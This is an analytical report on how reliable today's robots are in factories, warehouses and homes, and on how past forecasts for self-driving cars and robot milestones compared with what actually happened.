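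Robots are much further from assembling furniture than from handling laundry. In the closest attempt at furniture assembly, a robot at Berkeley positions one type of wooden plank while a person does all the screwing. For laundry, Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. DYNA Robotics has folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers, with a 99% acceptance rate, but towels are much more uniform than a family's clothes.

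Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main obstacle and speed a lesser one. Robots usually take three to ten times as long as people, but they can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot working at a third of human speed does as much as a person does in 6.7 hours, nearly a full shift. At a tenth of human speed, it does only two hours' worth, so in a factory, long hours don't make up for the low speed of the slowest robots. In a home, a slow robot can work while its owner is out.

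The ratings are judgements based on uneven evidence, much of it from the robots' makers. For example, Rivière and Denain infer from customers' years of continued use that underwater vehicles are more than 99% reliable. The report dates from February 2026, before Figure's trials in which its robot made two-thirds of the beds in unfamiliar homes. Those trials strengthen the evidence on tidying, but they were tests, not paid work.

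### Records from two factories

In 2025, two Figure 02 humanoids worked in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). Their only task was to take three sheet-metal parts from racks and place them on a welding fixture, to within 5 millimetres, for conventional robots to weld. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that they handled more than 90,000 parts over more than 1,250 hours.

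The robots averaged 72 parts an hour, or 24 sets of three. At the 84-second cycle BMW's line required, constant work would have loaded about 43 sets an hour, so the robots achieved a little over half of that. They may have spent some of the lost time waiting for the line. The 1,250 hours amount to about 25 weeks of ten-hour shifts in a pilot that lasted 11 months.

Figure wanted its robots to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, with no human intervention during a shift. Its account gives these targets but not the rates the robots achieved. At 24 sets an hour, a 99% success rate would mean two or three failed cycles in a ten-hour shift, and the robot would have to correct each one itself to avoid human intervention. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, BMW has since chosen a different job for the next model, Figure 03, which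 will sort parts in logistics.

ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel-hub bearings, uses about a dozen Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics to load and move parts. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that over a year the robots handled more than 60,000 parts in around 1,000 hours, with a success rate above 98%. It doesn't identify who measured the rate or what counted as a failure. The 1,000 hours must be the total for all the robots, because otherwise each would have handled only about five parts an hour. On average, each robot ran for roughly two working weeks in the year.

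Leju and ZhaoFeng's robots couldn't grip the parts steadily when they arrived at the workshop, and they needed about 15,000 practice grasps. They could succeed more than 95% of the time in the laboratory, but the workshop had oil stains, changing light and people walking past. The companies had to keep adding data from the production line to reach 98%.

Few other humanoids have records even this detailed. Agility Robotics, an American company, reports more than 65,000 operating hours at nine facilities for its robot Digit, according to da Costa, in *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street*. These hours show that Digit has been used, but without a count of failures they don't show how well it worked. Sales are a stricter test. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) found that Agility's filing listed revenue of only $174,362 for the first half of 2026, and that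 its best-known customer had three of the robots. It also cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but that only a few thousand are working, since most of the others went into entertainment.

### What 98% means on a production line

A success rate per attempt is easier to judge as a number of failures per hour. If a cycle takes t seconds and succeeds with probability p,

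failures per hour = (3,600/t) × (1 − p).

A Kuavo takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, or 90 to 103 cycles an hour, so at 98% it fails about twice an hour. A skilled person takes about 15 seconds, and ZhaoFeng wants the robots to match that. The table shows what would happen to the number of failures:

| Success rate | Failures per hour at 40 seconds a cycle | Failures per hour at 15 seconds a cycle |
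|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 99.9% | 0.09 | 0.24 |

A faster robot with the same success rate needs attention more often. To work at human speed and still fail only twice an hour, a Kuavo would need a success rate of about 99.2%.

How much a failure matters depends on whether the robot can recover without help. A robot that detects that it has missed a part and picks it up again loses half a minute. Other failures need a person to clear them. ZhaoFeng has adapted 15 robots to 15 workstations, and if all of them ran at once, they would fail about 30 times an hour. If each failure took two minutes to clear, that would keep one person busy full-time. Because each robot takes 2.5 times as long as a person, the 15 robots would do the work of about six people. They could still save money, particularly at night, but much less than one would expect from 15 robots with a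 98% success rate.

Robots work more reliably at a slower pace. In a 24-hour run, for example, DYNA's towel-folding model folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate, or about one failure every four to five hours.

### Five million robots in fixed surroundings

The International Federation of Robotics counted a record five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. It defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator, so a robot can be counted without being able to see or make decisions.

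Welding robots in car factories are far more reliable. BMW Group says a body shop at its Spartanburg plant, where Figure 02 also worked, has more than 2,000 robots. The shop builds 1,450 car bodies a day with about 6,000 weld spots each, and 99% of the welding is automatic, so robots make about 8.6 million welds a day. If 99.9% of those welds succeeded, each car would leave with about six bad ones.

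Conventional welding robots can be more reliable than robots that take parts from racks because engineers have removed most of what could go wrong. A fixture clamps the metal in the same position for every car, so the arm can repeat one path. If that path is a millimetre off, the error is the same every time, and an engineer can correct it once. Taking a part from a rack is slightly different each time, so correcting one mistake doesn't prevent the next. At BMW, Figure 02 took parts from racks and set them on the fixture for conventional robots to weld.

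Fixed surroundings are expensive to change, however. According to City News Service, a fixed arm can finish a cycle in as little as 10 seconds, but smaller manufacturers often switch products, and the arm can't simply resume work after a tool change. People still do most of the loading in these workshops, and a slower, more adaptable robot might be worth its cost there.

People disagree about how much work of this kind exists. Rivière and Denain describe the view that factories have already divided their work between specialised machines and people employed mainly to think, so more dexterous robots would add little. The opposing view is that cheaper, more general robots would let small firms automate for the first time. ZhaoFeng's workshop is a small example in favour of the second view.

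### How much help robots get

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (13 October 2026) describes what other companies have done with its models. Actor runs a wheel loader that fills a dump truck at a commercial site in Utah with no operator inside the machine, though there could be one elsewhere. After four days of work with the service, Almond had a two-armed robot smooth the edges of spacers used in building the robot itself. Other partners harvest strawberries, portion food in commercial kitchens and help feed cows, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*.

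The range of tasks is impressive, but none of them worked without customization. The partners had to record demonstrations, train a model, test it and use the failures to decide what to record next. It is also unclear whether customers will pay. Understanding Robots cites a report that Physical Intelligence doesn't yet charge its partners for access, and *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the company has no revenue.

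Two partners published measurements in an earlier post (Physical Intelligence, 2026). Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in warehouses, ran a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Weave, which folds laundry in San Francisco, halved human interventions per load by adding its own recordings to the model's pretraining data. At both companies, remote staff step in when the model gets stuck. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) gives Weave's autonomy as 92% and Ultra's speed as 165 items an hour.

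If autonomy is the share of time a robot works without help, a robot with 96.4% autonomy needs about 17 minutes of help in an eight-hour shift. That could be 17 interventions of a minute each or about a hundred of ten seconds, which would disrupt the staff far more. At 92% autonomy, one person could in theory look after 12 robots. But if the robots need help at random times, two or more would need it at once about a quarter of the time. With six robots, this would happen about 8% of the time.

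Home robots depend on people much more than factory and warehouse robots do. NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, can open a door by itself but probably can't handle a task that takes more than 30 seconds, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. For anything harder, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee in California steers the robot, seeing through its cameras.

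NEO is slow even when a person controls it. smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press test in which the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled all these movements, so better autonomy alone wouldn't have made the robot quick.

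1X records these sessions to train NEO, so the robot should need less help over time. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes a social contract in which early buyers supply data from their homes, although they can refuse. Owners can also use privacy controls to keep the robot out of the bathroom, but then it can't clean there.

In April 2026, 1X (2026) said its new factory could build 10,000 robots a year. The first ones were going to its own laboratory and to home tests within the company, and it planned to deliver to customers later in the year. Nobody outside the company yet knows, therefore, what share of NEO's work a remote operator will do in ordinary homes. That share matters as much as the price, because an operator working an hour a day at $20 an hour would cost about $600 a month, more than the subscription.

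### How demonstrations and small trials mislead

A video shows that a robot did something once. If a robot succeeds in 30% of attempts and its makers film ten, the chance of recording at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Long uncut recordings are better evidence of reliability. Figure released an hour of footage of its robot sorting packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, and viewers could see it struggle and recover. The robot was also about four times slower than an average worker, which a short, sped-up clip could have hidden. Makers often speed up videos of tidying robots, by as much as ten times.

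Viewers of a robot video may not know whether the robot is acting alone. For *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), Token Runner looked at ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from Figure, included a statement that the robot was autonomous, one had a partial label, and five had no statement either way. Token Runner didn't check the tenth.

The conditions of a demonstration matter as much as how it is edited. Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door with a key, but Rivière and Denain noticed that it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that lock. The robot succeeded about 52% of the time across the company's set of similar challenges. Google DeepMind's robot laced a shoe in 70% of attempts from a neat starting arrangement and 40% from a messy one, despite 3,000 demonstrations of the messy version.

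A robot's measured failure rate can depend heavily on which tasks are tested. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks. Figure's robots failed 44% of their trials in strangers' homes. Without the same tasks and scoring rules, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the robots.

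Small numbers of trials add a further uncertainty. Robocurve's result for GPT-6 Astra, which put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, looks like 95% reliability. The 95% confidence interval consists of the true success rates p that are reasonably compatible with this result. Its lower limit is the rate at which 19 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.751.

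At the upper limit, 19 or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p²⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.999.

The robot might therefore fail one time in four, which would make it useless in a factory, or one time in a thousand, which would make it as good as the best warehouse robots.

Showing high reliability takes many more attempts. By the same reasoning as for deaths per mile, a robot has to succeed 299 times in a row before we can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 99%, and 2,995 times for 99.9%. At 40 seconds a cycle, those runs take about 3 hours and 33 hours. If each attempt is a half-hour load of laundry, the shorter run takes about 150 hours, and someone has to crumple the clothes again after each attempt.

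Even after 299 successes in one kitchen, we know very little about how well a robot would work in another. A better test would spread the attempts over many places, but that takes more work. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes RoboArena, which divides this work among volunteers. They compare two policies at a time, and the results produce a ranking like the one for chess players. But according to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams often failed to finish the comparisons they had taken on. That could distort the ranking if they tended to drop the ones their own policy was losing.

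### Hands, touch, batteries and safety

Some robot failures require changes to hardware, not better software. At BMW, the forearm failed more often than any other part of Figure 02 because it has to fit three joints and their electronics into a small space and handle the heat they produce. A circuit board in the forearm passed signals to the wrist motors through cables that moved with the arm. In Figure 03, the company removed the board and the moving cables and connected each wrist motor directly to the main computer.

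Touch sensing has mattered less for completing tasks than some roboticists expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of the challenges that Physical Intelligence attempted said he had thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. The company's robots did both using only cameras and more demonstrations, though the robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key. 1X has given NEO's hands touch sensors and force control, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, points out that good hands still need reliable autonomy to be useful.

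Batteries limit how long a robot can work without a break. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours and wheeled ones for 10 to 20, according to Rivière and Denain, though wheels struggle on rough or sloping ground. NEO's 842 watt-hour battery lasts about four hours, according to the maker's figures in Mchunu's *1X NEO Review (2026)*. That is an average of about 210 watts for walking, moving the arms and running the computer. A robot like this would need at least two recharges or battery changes for a ten-hour shift, and heavier work or a larger computer would drain the battery faster.

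A weak network connection can stop a robot from working. Most of Physical Intelligence's partners ran its models in the cloud, and some had connection problems. Sunday Robotics, which is developing a home robot, moved its software onto the robot because delays on home Wi-Fi were making it perform worse.

Factories usually keep people away from moving robots for safety. Vulcan's zone has no people in it, and Market Business News reports that BMW added safety barriers and partitions for Figure 02. A gate can cut the power to a conventional arm when someone walks in, but a robot that has to balance falls over without power. NEO weighs 30 kilograms and walks at about 1.4 metres a second, so it has about 29 joules of energy when it walks into someone. A fall that lowers its centre of gravity by 80 centimetres releases about 235 joules, eight times as much.

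A home robot can't work behind a fence, so its makers have to limit the harm it can do when something goes wrong. 1X has kept NEO light, covered it in soft material and initially blocked it from cooking. Each precaution narrows the work NEO can do.

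## How earlier forecasts turned out

For more than a decade, companies have predicted when cars and robots will work without a person, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to check them. A forecaster can misjudge when a machine will first do a task, when it will do the task reliably, or when such machines will become common.

Self-driving cars have taken decades to get from early demonstrations to limited public use. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who worked at MIT and co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, recalls seeing a talk in 1987 about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. In 2026 he could take a Waymo across San Francisco, but Waymos were still a very small share of the city's cars. Brooks estimates that software typically takes 20 years or more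 to spread and that hardware takes longer, though he picked the examples himself.

### Elon Musk's dates

In 2016, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said a Tesla would be able to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York in about two years, according to CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* (2025). He also promised a demonstration drive in 2017. Early in 2018, Tesla still called the drive "upcoming" in a letter to shareholders, as The Drive's *Tesla Still Planning Coast to Coast Autonomous Drive* reported. Musk admitted that he had "obviously missed the mark" and said Tesla could probably do it in three months, or six at most, but Tesla missed that deadline too.

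A demonstration has to work only once, but even that is difficult over a route of about 2,800 miles. If a car needs help at random, once every m miles on average, its chance of finishing without help is e^(−2,800/m). For a 50% chance, m has to be about 4,000 miles.

A car that needed help every 4,000 miles could complete the demonstration, but a driverless taxi has to be far more reliable. Human drivers have an injury crash about once every 670,000 miles on city streets, according to the IIHS figures. The gap is large even though many interventions don't prevent a crash.

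In 2019, Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. He was "very confident", CBS News reported in *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*. No Tesla was fully autonomous at the time, as *Elon Musk promises fleet of 1 million Tesla ‘robotaxis’ in 2020* noted. In December 2020, Shaw asked where the robotaxis were in *Elon Musk Promised 1 Million Tesla Robotaxis by the End of 2020*.

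Musk's forecast was wrong mainly about reliability, rather than about how fast robotaxis would spread. He expected owners to add their own cars to a ride-hailing app, with Tesla taking 25% to 30% of the revenue, so many of the cars would already have been on the road if the software had been good enough. Tesla first ran a few taxis in Austin without a supervisor in January 2026, five years after the deadline, and about 1,500 were registered in Texas that November, 0.15% of the million he had forecast.

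On 23 July 2025, Musk said Tesla would probably offer autonomous ride-hailing to half the US population by the end of the year (CleanTechnica, *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered*, 2026). Tesla had little driverless experience. That April it had reported about 50,000 driverless miles, all by new cars moving from the production line to the factory's outbound lot, while Waymo had nearly 100 million (CleanTechnica, *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss*, 2025).

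In October Musk announced 500 cars for Austin by the end of the year, but in November he spoke of doubling the fleet to about 60. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that paying customers in Austin still rode with a safety monitor at the end of the year. Tesla had also not started driverless service in any of the six other cities Musk had named.

### The carmakers' promises

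Established carmakers were also too optimistic. In 2016, Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride-hailing service by 2021, but it had no such service that year. In 2017, General Motors told investors it would launch driverless taxis in big cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in 2022, suspended them in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and closed in December 2024.

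Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had target dates of 2025 or earlier. By Brooks's count, none had come true by January 2026, and the executives had withdrawn some of them.

All 18 forecasts in Brooks's chart failed, but he assembled it to illustrate how strong the hype was, so it isn't a fair sample of what people expected. He is also strict about what counts as self-driving. The executives had cars to sell and investors to impress, so we can't infer much from their record about forecasters with nothing at stake.

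### Rodney Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published his own dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most give a year before which something will not happen. The latest review is from July 2026: Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, marks seven more predictions as settled, some of them 18 months early, and leaves 19 open. These are the ones that bear most directly on embodied autonomy, along with one about conversation:

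| Prediction | Brooks's date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Brooks already counts this as correct |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with any pick-up and drop-off point | Not before 2032 | Waymo had a very similar service by the end of 2024 |
| A robot that takes a package from a van to inside the front door | Laboratory: not before 2025; in use: not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration, according to Brooks |
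| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task, according to Brooks |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory: not before 2026 | No demonstration by July 2026, according to Brooks |
| A conversational agent with long-term memory that doesn't fall into repeated patterns | Laboratory: not before 2023; in use: 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |

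Brooks's biggest miss is the taxi service he didn't expect before 2032. He acknowledges that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this" but denies that it is what companies had promised, because people still help the cars. Besides the remote assistants, customer agents talk to passengers, and gig workers go out to close doors that passengers leave open.

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights, but some sent requests for staff to confirm what to do. The requests came faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting for a reply blocked intersections.

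Even so, the software does the driving, so Brooks was about eight years too pessimistic by the ordinary meaning of "driverless". He has a stronger objection based on his forecast's wording about pick-up and drop-off points, since Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him off at his house.

Brooks has been more accurate about how quickly the taxis would spread. He now counts services with remote help towards his prediction about 50 cities. In July he expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026, which meant it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. By November Waymo was in 15 metropolitan areas, up from five cities a year earlier, so it would have to grow a little more than threefold. Brooks will probably still be right, but he treated the question as settled too soon.

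Predictions that something won't happen before a certain year are easier to get right, because delays can't make them wrong. Brooks said electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. Their share was below 8.5% in 2025, so he counts the prediction as correct, though he calls it "probably wildly optimistic". His record therefore shows good judgement mainly compared with people who expected the same things much sooner.

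Brooks also scores some of his predictions generously. He predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts that prediction as a success because of large language models. Yet he explains elsewhere in the same scorecard that those models are a form of deep learning.

### Laundry, LEGO and a foot race

Researchers with no product to sell have made forecasts too. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times about when AI will be able to do particular tasks. In May and June 2016, 352 researchers answered the first survey, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Each task went to a random subset, and 28 to 35 people answered for each of the three physical tasks. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers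 and averaged the curves. The median date for a task is when its average curve reaches 50%.

| Task | Median date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | Robots fold well, but not shown at this speed |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with general-purpose robot hardware | Late 2024 | Very probably not met |
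| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets, on two legs | Spring 2028 | Met in speed by April 2026, though not in such a race |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade and passes plagiarism checks | Early 2026 | Met by about 2023 |
| Write readable code for simple algorithms such as sorting a list | Summer 2024 | Met by about the end of 2022 |

Whether robots have met the laundry milestone depends on how literally one reads the task. If reliably folding simple items such as towels and T-shirts is enough, they have met it, a few years late. But the survey also required human speed, and most robots are still several times slower than people.

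The closest comparison to assembling LEGO is assembling IKEA furniture, which Epoch AI put in its lowest category. "Any LEGO set" includes sets with thousands of small pieces that must fit tightly, so a robot that joins a few bricks wouldn't qualify.

If speed is the test, robots reached the running milestone about two years earlier than forecast. The robot that won Beijing's half-marathon in April 2026 averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 kilometres, while the fastest men take about 12 and a half minutes in a race of only that distance. A stricter test would be an actual 5-kilometre race against the best runners, with no human help for the robot.

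The forecasts are also hard to check because the researchers predicted when each task would become feasible, rather than when someone would do it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A laboratory might be able to build a fast laundry robot within a year but never try. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus avoid some of this ambiguity by setting rules in advance for how to settle each question.

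The 2024 paper reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, with about 250 answers per task. The researchers still expected the three physical tasks to be feasible within ten years. Wiring a new house was the only physical task they expected to take longer, at 17 years.

### Physical tasks and language tasks

These results appear to support a popular view that forecasters expected physical skills too soon and language skills too late. Researchers' revised forecasts also fit this view. ChatGPT appeared shortly after the 2022 survey, and a year later the median forecast for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people had moved from 2060 to 2047. The forecasts for laundry and LEGO hardly changed.

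The record is too small to establish the pattern, though. Even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, about half the tasks would be achieved after their median dates. With three independent tasks, there would be a 50% chance that at least two were late, so two late physical tasks out of three are no evidence of a general bias.

The language tasks aren't independent, so they add less evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks would. Large language models learned to write essays and code at about the same time, so both successes reflect a single surprise about the same technology. Not every forecaster underestimated progress in language. Brooks scored his own forecast about conversational agents as too optimistic.

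Forecast dates also depend on how surveyors ask the question. In 2023, they asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better than people, and asked others for the probability of this by fixed years. The median forecast was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. Since the question format can shift forecasts this much, an error of two or three years on a single task means little.

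Small samples can make forecasts even less reliable. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), one set of answers about assembling LEGO comes from only four people, whose estimates of when AI would have a 50% chance of doing it ranged from 0 to 60 years. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys were machine-learning researchers, and roboticists might have given different dates for physical tasks.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that few people check such forecasts systematically. The survey it scores mainly tracks progress towards automating AI research, so it can't establish how well people predict progress in robotics.

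Forecasts for physical tasks also erred in different directions. Running came sooner than expected, while laundry and LEGO came later. This fits the evidence that simulation is much better for training legs than for training hands. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' forecasts for the running race moved about three and a half years closer, but with around 40 such comparisons, one shift of that size could be chance.

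## What is forecast now and why forecasters disagree

Current forecasts for robots range from less than two years to never, partly because forecasters have different events in mind. In Patel's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gives a date for a robot housekeeper. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate a much harder milestone. Cotra defines it as AI that could run its own mines, factories and power plants, and keep growing, if every person died.

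The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* includes forecasts about driverless taxis. Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) lists companies' targets for humanoid robots, and the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) gives a target from the robot maker AgiBot. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports a bank's forecast of shipments. Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) estimates what factories could build if demand surged.

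Two further forecasts, the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027 and Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), start from AI that can already do people's cognitive work.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | June 2026 | Humanoids shipped in China | 50,000 in 2026 |
| AgiBot | July 2026 | Large-scale use of robots in factories | 2026 and 2027 |
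| Alex Gajewski, Pantograph | Autumn 2026 | A robot that can assemble its own siblings | In less than two years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2025 | Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips | Median 7.3% in 2027 |
| Dan Mayland, superforecaster | About the end of 2025 | The same | 2.2% in 2027, 17.3% in 2030 |
| Hyundai | Reported in 2026 | Humanoids begin replacing warehouse workers at its Georgia plant | By 2028 |
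| GXO Logistics | Reported in 2026 | Up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids at work | Over four years from 2027 |
| Samsung | Reported in 2026 | Its factories fully or almost fully automated | By 2030 |
| Sergey Levine | 2025 | A robot that runs a house as well as a human housekeeper | Median 2030 |
| Denain and Rivière | April 2026 | Humanoids built per year, if demand surges at the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030, 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
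| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | First general AI system, including a robot assembly task | Median October 2032 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Undated | AI that needs no human labour | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Timothy B. Lee | Undated | The same | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | Superintelligent AI directs a rapid build-up of robots | A scenario with no probability attached |
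| Damon Binder | August 2026 | A fully automated economy doubles its output | About every year, with no starting date |

The companies' dates are targets, and earlier targets for self-driving cars mostly slipped by years. Forecasts of humanoid robot shipments, by contrast, have recently been too low. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 14,000 to 28,000, then to 50,000. In February, UBS forecast demand for 30,000 worldwide and expected only a small proportion to do even simple work autonomously, according to *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026). The research firm Counterpoint found that more than 60% of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, according to Hindustan Times. Shipments can therefore exceed a forecast without a matching increase in useful work.

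Levine first said a housekeeping robot was "single-digit years" away, and agreed that five was a good median only after Patel pressed him for a number. He also said it would take some luck. The robot he has in mind would follow standing instructions for six months or a year, such as having dinner ready at six and doing the laundry on Saturdays. Levine thinks more about when robots will start learning from useful work, and he hoped to have something in real use within one or two years. About a year later, Physical Intelligence's partners were folding laundry and packing orders with its models, though remote staff still stepped in. His short-range forecast has more or less come true, but that is little evidence of when the housekeeping robot will arrive.

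Gajewski's forecast assumes that robots will soon be reliably dexterous, which is most of the difficulty. Rivière and Denain put furniture assembly in their lowest category, even though their test only required a robot to build something like an IKEA dressing table, without training on that model of table, in no more than four times the time a person needs. A humanoid is much harder to build. Robot arms already help make other robots on production lines, so the forecast could come true in a weak sense if "assemble" includes doing a few steps at a prepared workstation.

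### Driverless taxis

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of American ride-hailing trips would take place in cars that need nobody ready to take over. It gave them a baseline of 0.27% for the last quarter of 2024. If the share grows by a factor g each year, then after n years it is

share = 0.27% × gⁿ.

Mayland, who has an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, assumed that the share would double each year. Three doublings give 2.2% in 2027 and six give 17.3% in 2030. The experts' median forecast of 7.3% in 2027 is 27 times the baseline, which would require the share to triple each year. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the annual growth rate.

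Mayland thinks the experts may have given too little weight to regulation, manufacturing and the work of expanding city by city. In his view, capability builds up quickly but is put to use slowly. He says his forecast could be too low if regulators are lenient and Elon Musk manages to turn existing Teslas into driverless taxis all at once, or too high if an accident causes a backlash. One year without growth would halve his figure for 2030, to about 8.6%. California's decision in November 2026 to bar Waymo from freeways is a setback of this kind, though Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets.

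### Two questions about general AI

Metaculus has two questions about general AI with medians about four years apart. Its list of questions on AGI in July 2026 gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Only the later-dated question includes a physical task, but the criteria also differ in other ways:

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
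|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences, and a score in the top quarter on SAT mathematics | At least 75% in every subject of a large set of exam questions, and 90% on average |
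| Programming | None | Solve 90% of interview-level problems at the first attempt |
| Games | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | None |
| Robotics | None | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

One system has to meet every criterion in its column, so the slowest criterion determines the date. Current models do very well on exams and programming, so most of the gap probably comes from the tougher conversation test and the model car. If a forecaster expects an AI system to pass the conversation test in 2031 and build the car in 2032, removing the car requirement would bring the date forward by one year, not four. Metaculus doesn't ask for a separate date for each criterion, so robotics may account for anything from almost none of the gap to nearly all of it.

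Other forecasts of general AI may leave out robots entirely. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical.

### METR's comparison of driving with other skills

METR measures AI systems by their 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a system completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends this measure from software to other kinds of work. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, doubled only about every 20 months.

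METR used a different method for driving. It took the average distance between disengagements, when the driver takes over or the system switches off, from a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. It gave city and highway miles equal weight and converted them to time at 30 and 60 miles an hour. If disengagements happen at random, once every k minutes on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). Setting this to one half gives

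t = k ln 2 ≈ 0.69k.

Suppose a car averages 200 miles between disengagements, and half of those miles are in cities. That is five hours of driving, so the horizon is about three and a half hours.

METR doesn't explain why this horizon grew more slowly, but its method suggests one possible reason. It measured driving in real use and every other skill on benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, so developers can readily use reinforcement learning to improve on them. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing tests with real work, rather than from a difference between thinking and driving. Growth may also have been slower because Tesla's network has to fit on the car's computer, while a language model in a data centre can be made larger, and because developers have to collect more miles to find each new failure as failures become rarer.

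The driving data are also weak. Owners may use the software only where they expect it to work. If they later trust it on harder roads, the figures will understate its progress. METR considers it a bigger problem that Waymo, which is probably far ahead of Tesla, doesn't publish the necessary data. The 20-month figure is therefore a rough estimate for Tesla alone, and self-driving cars in general could improve faster.

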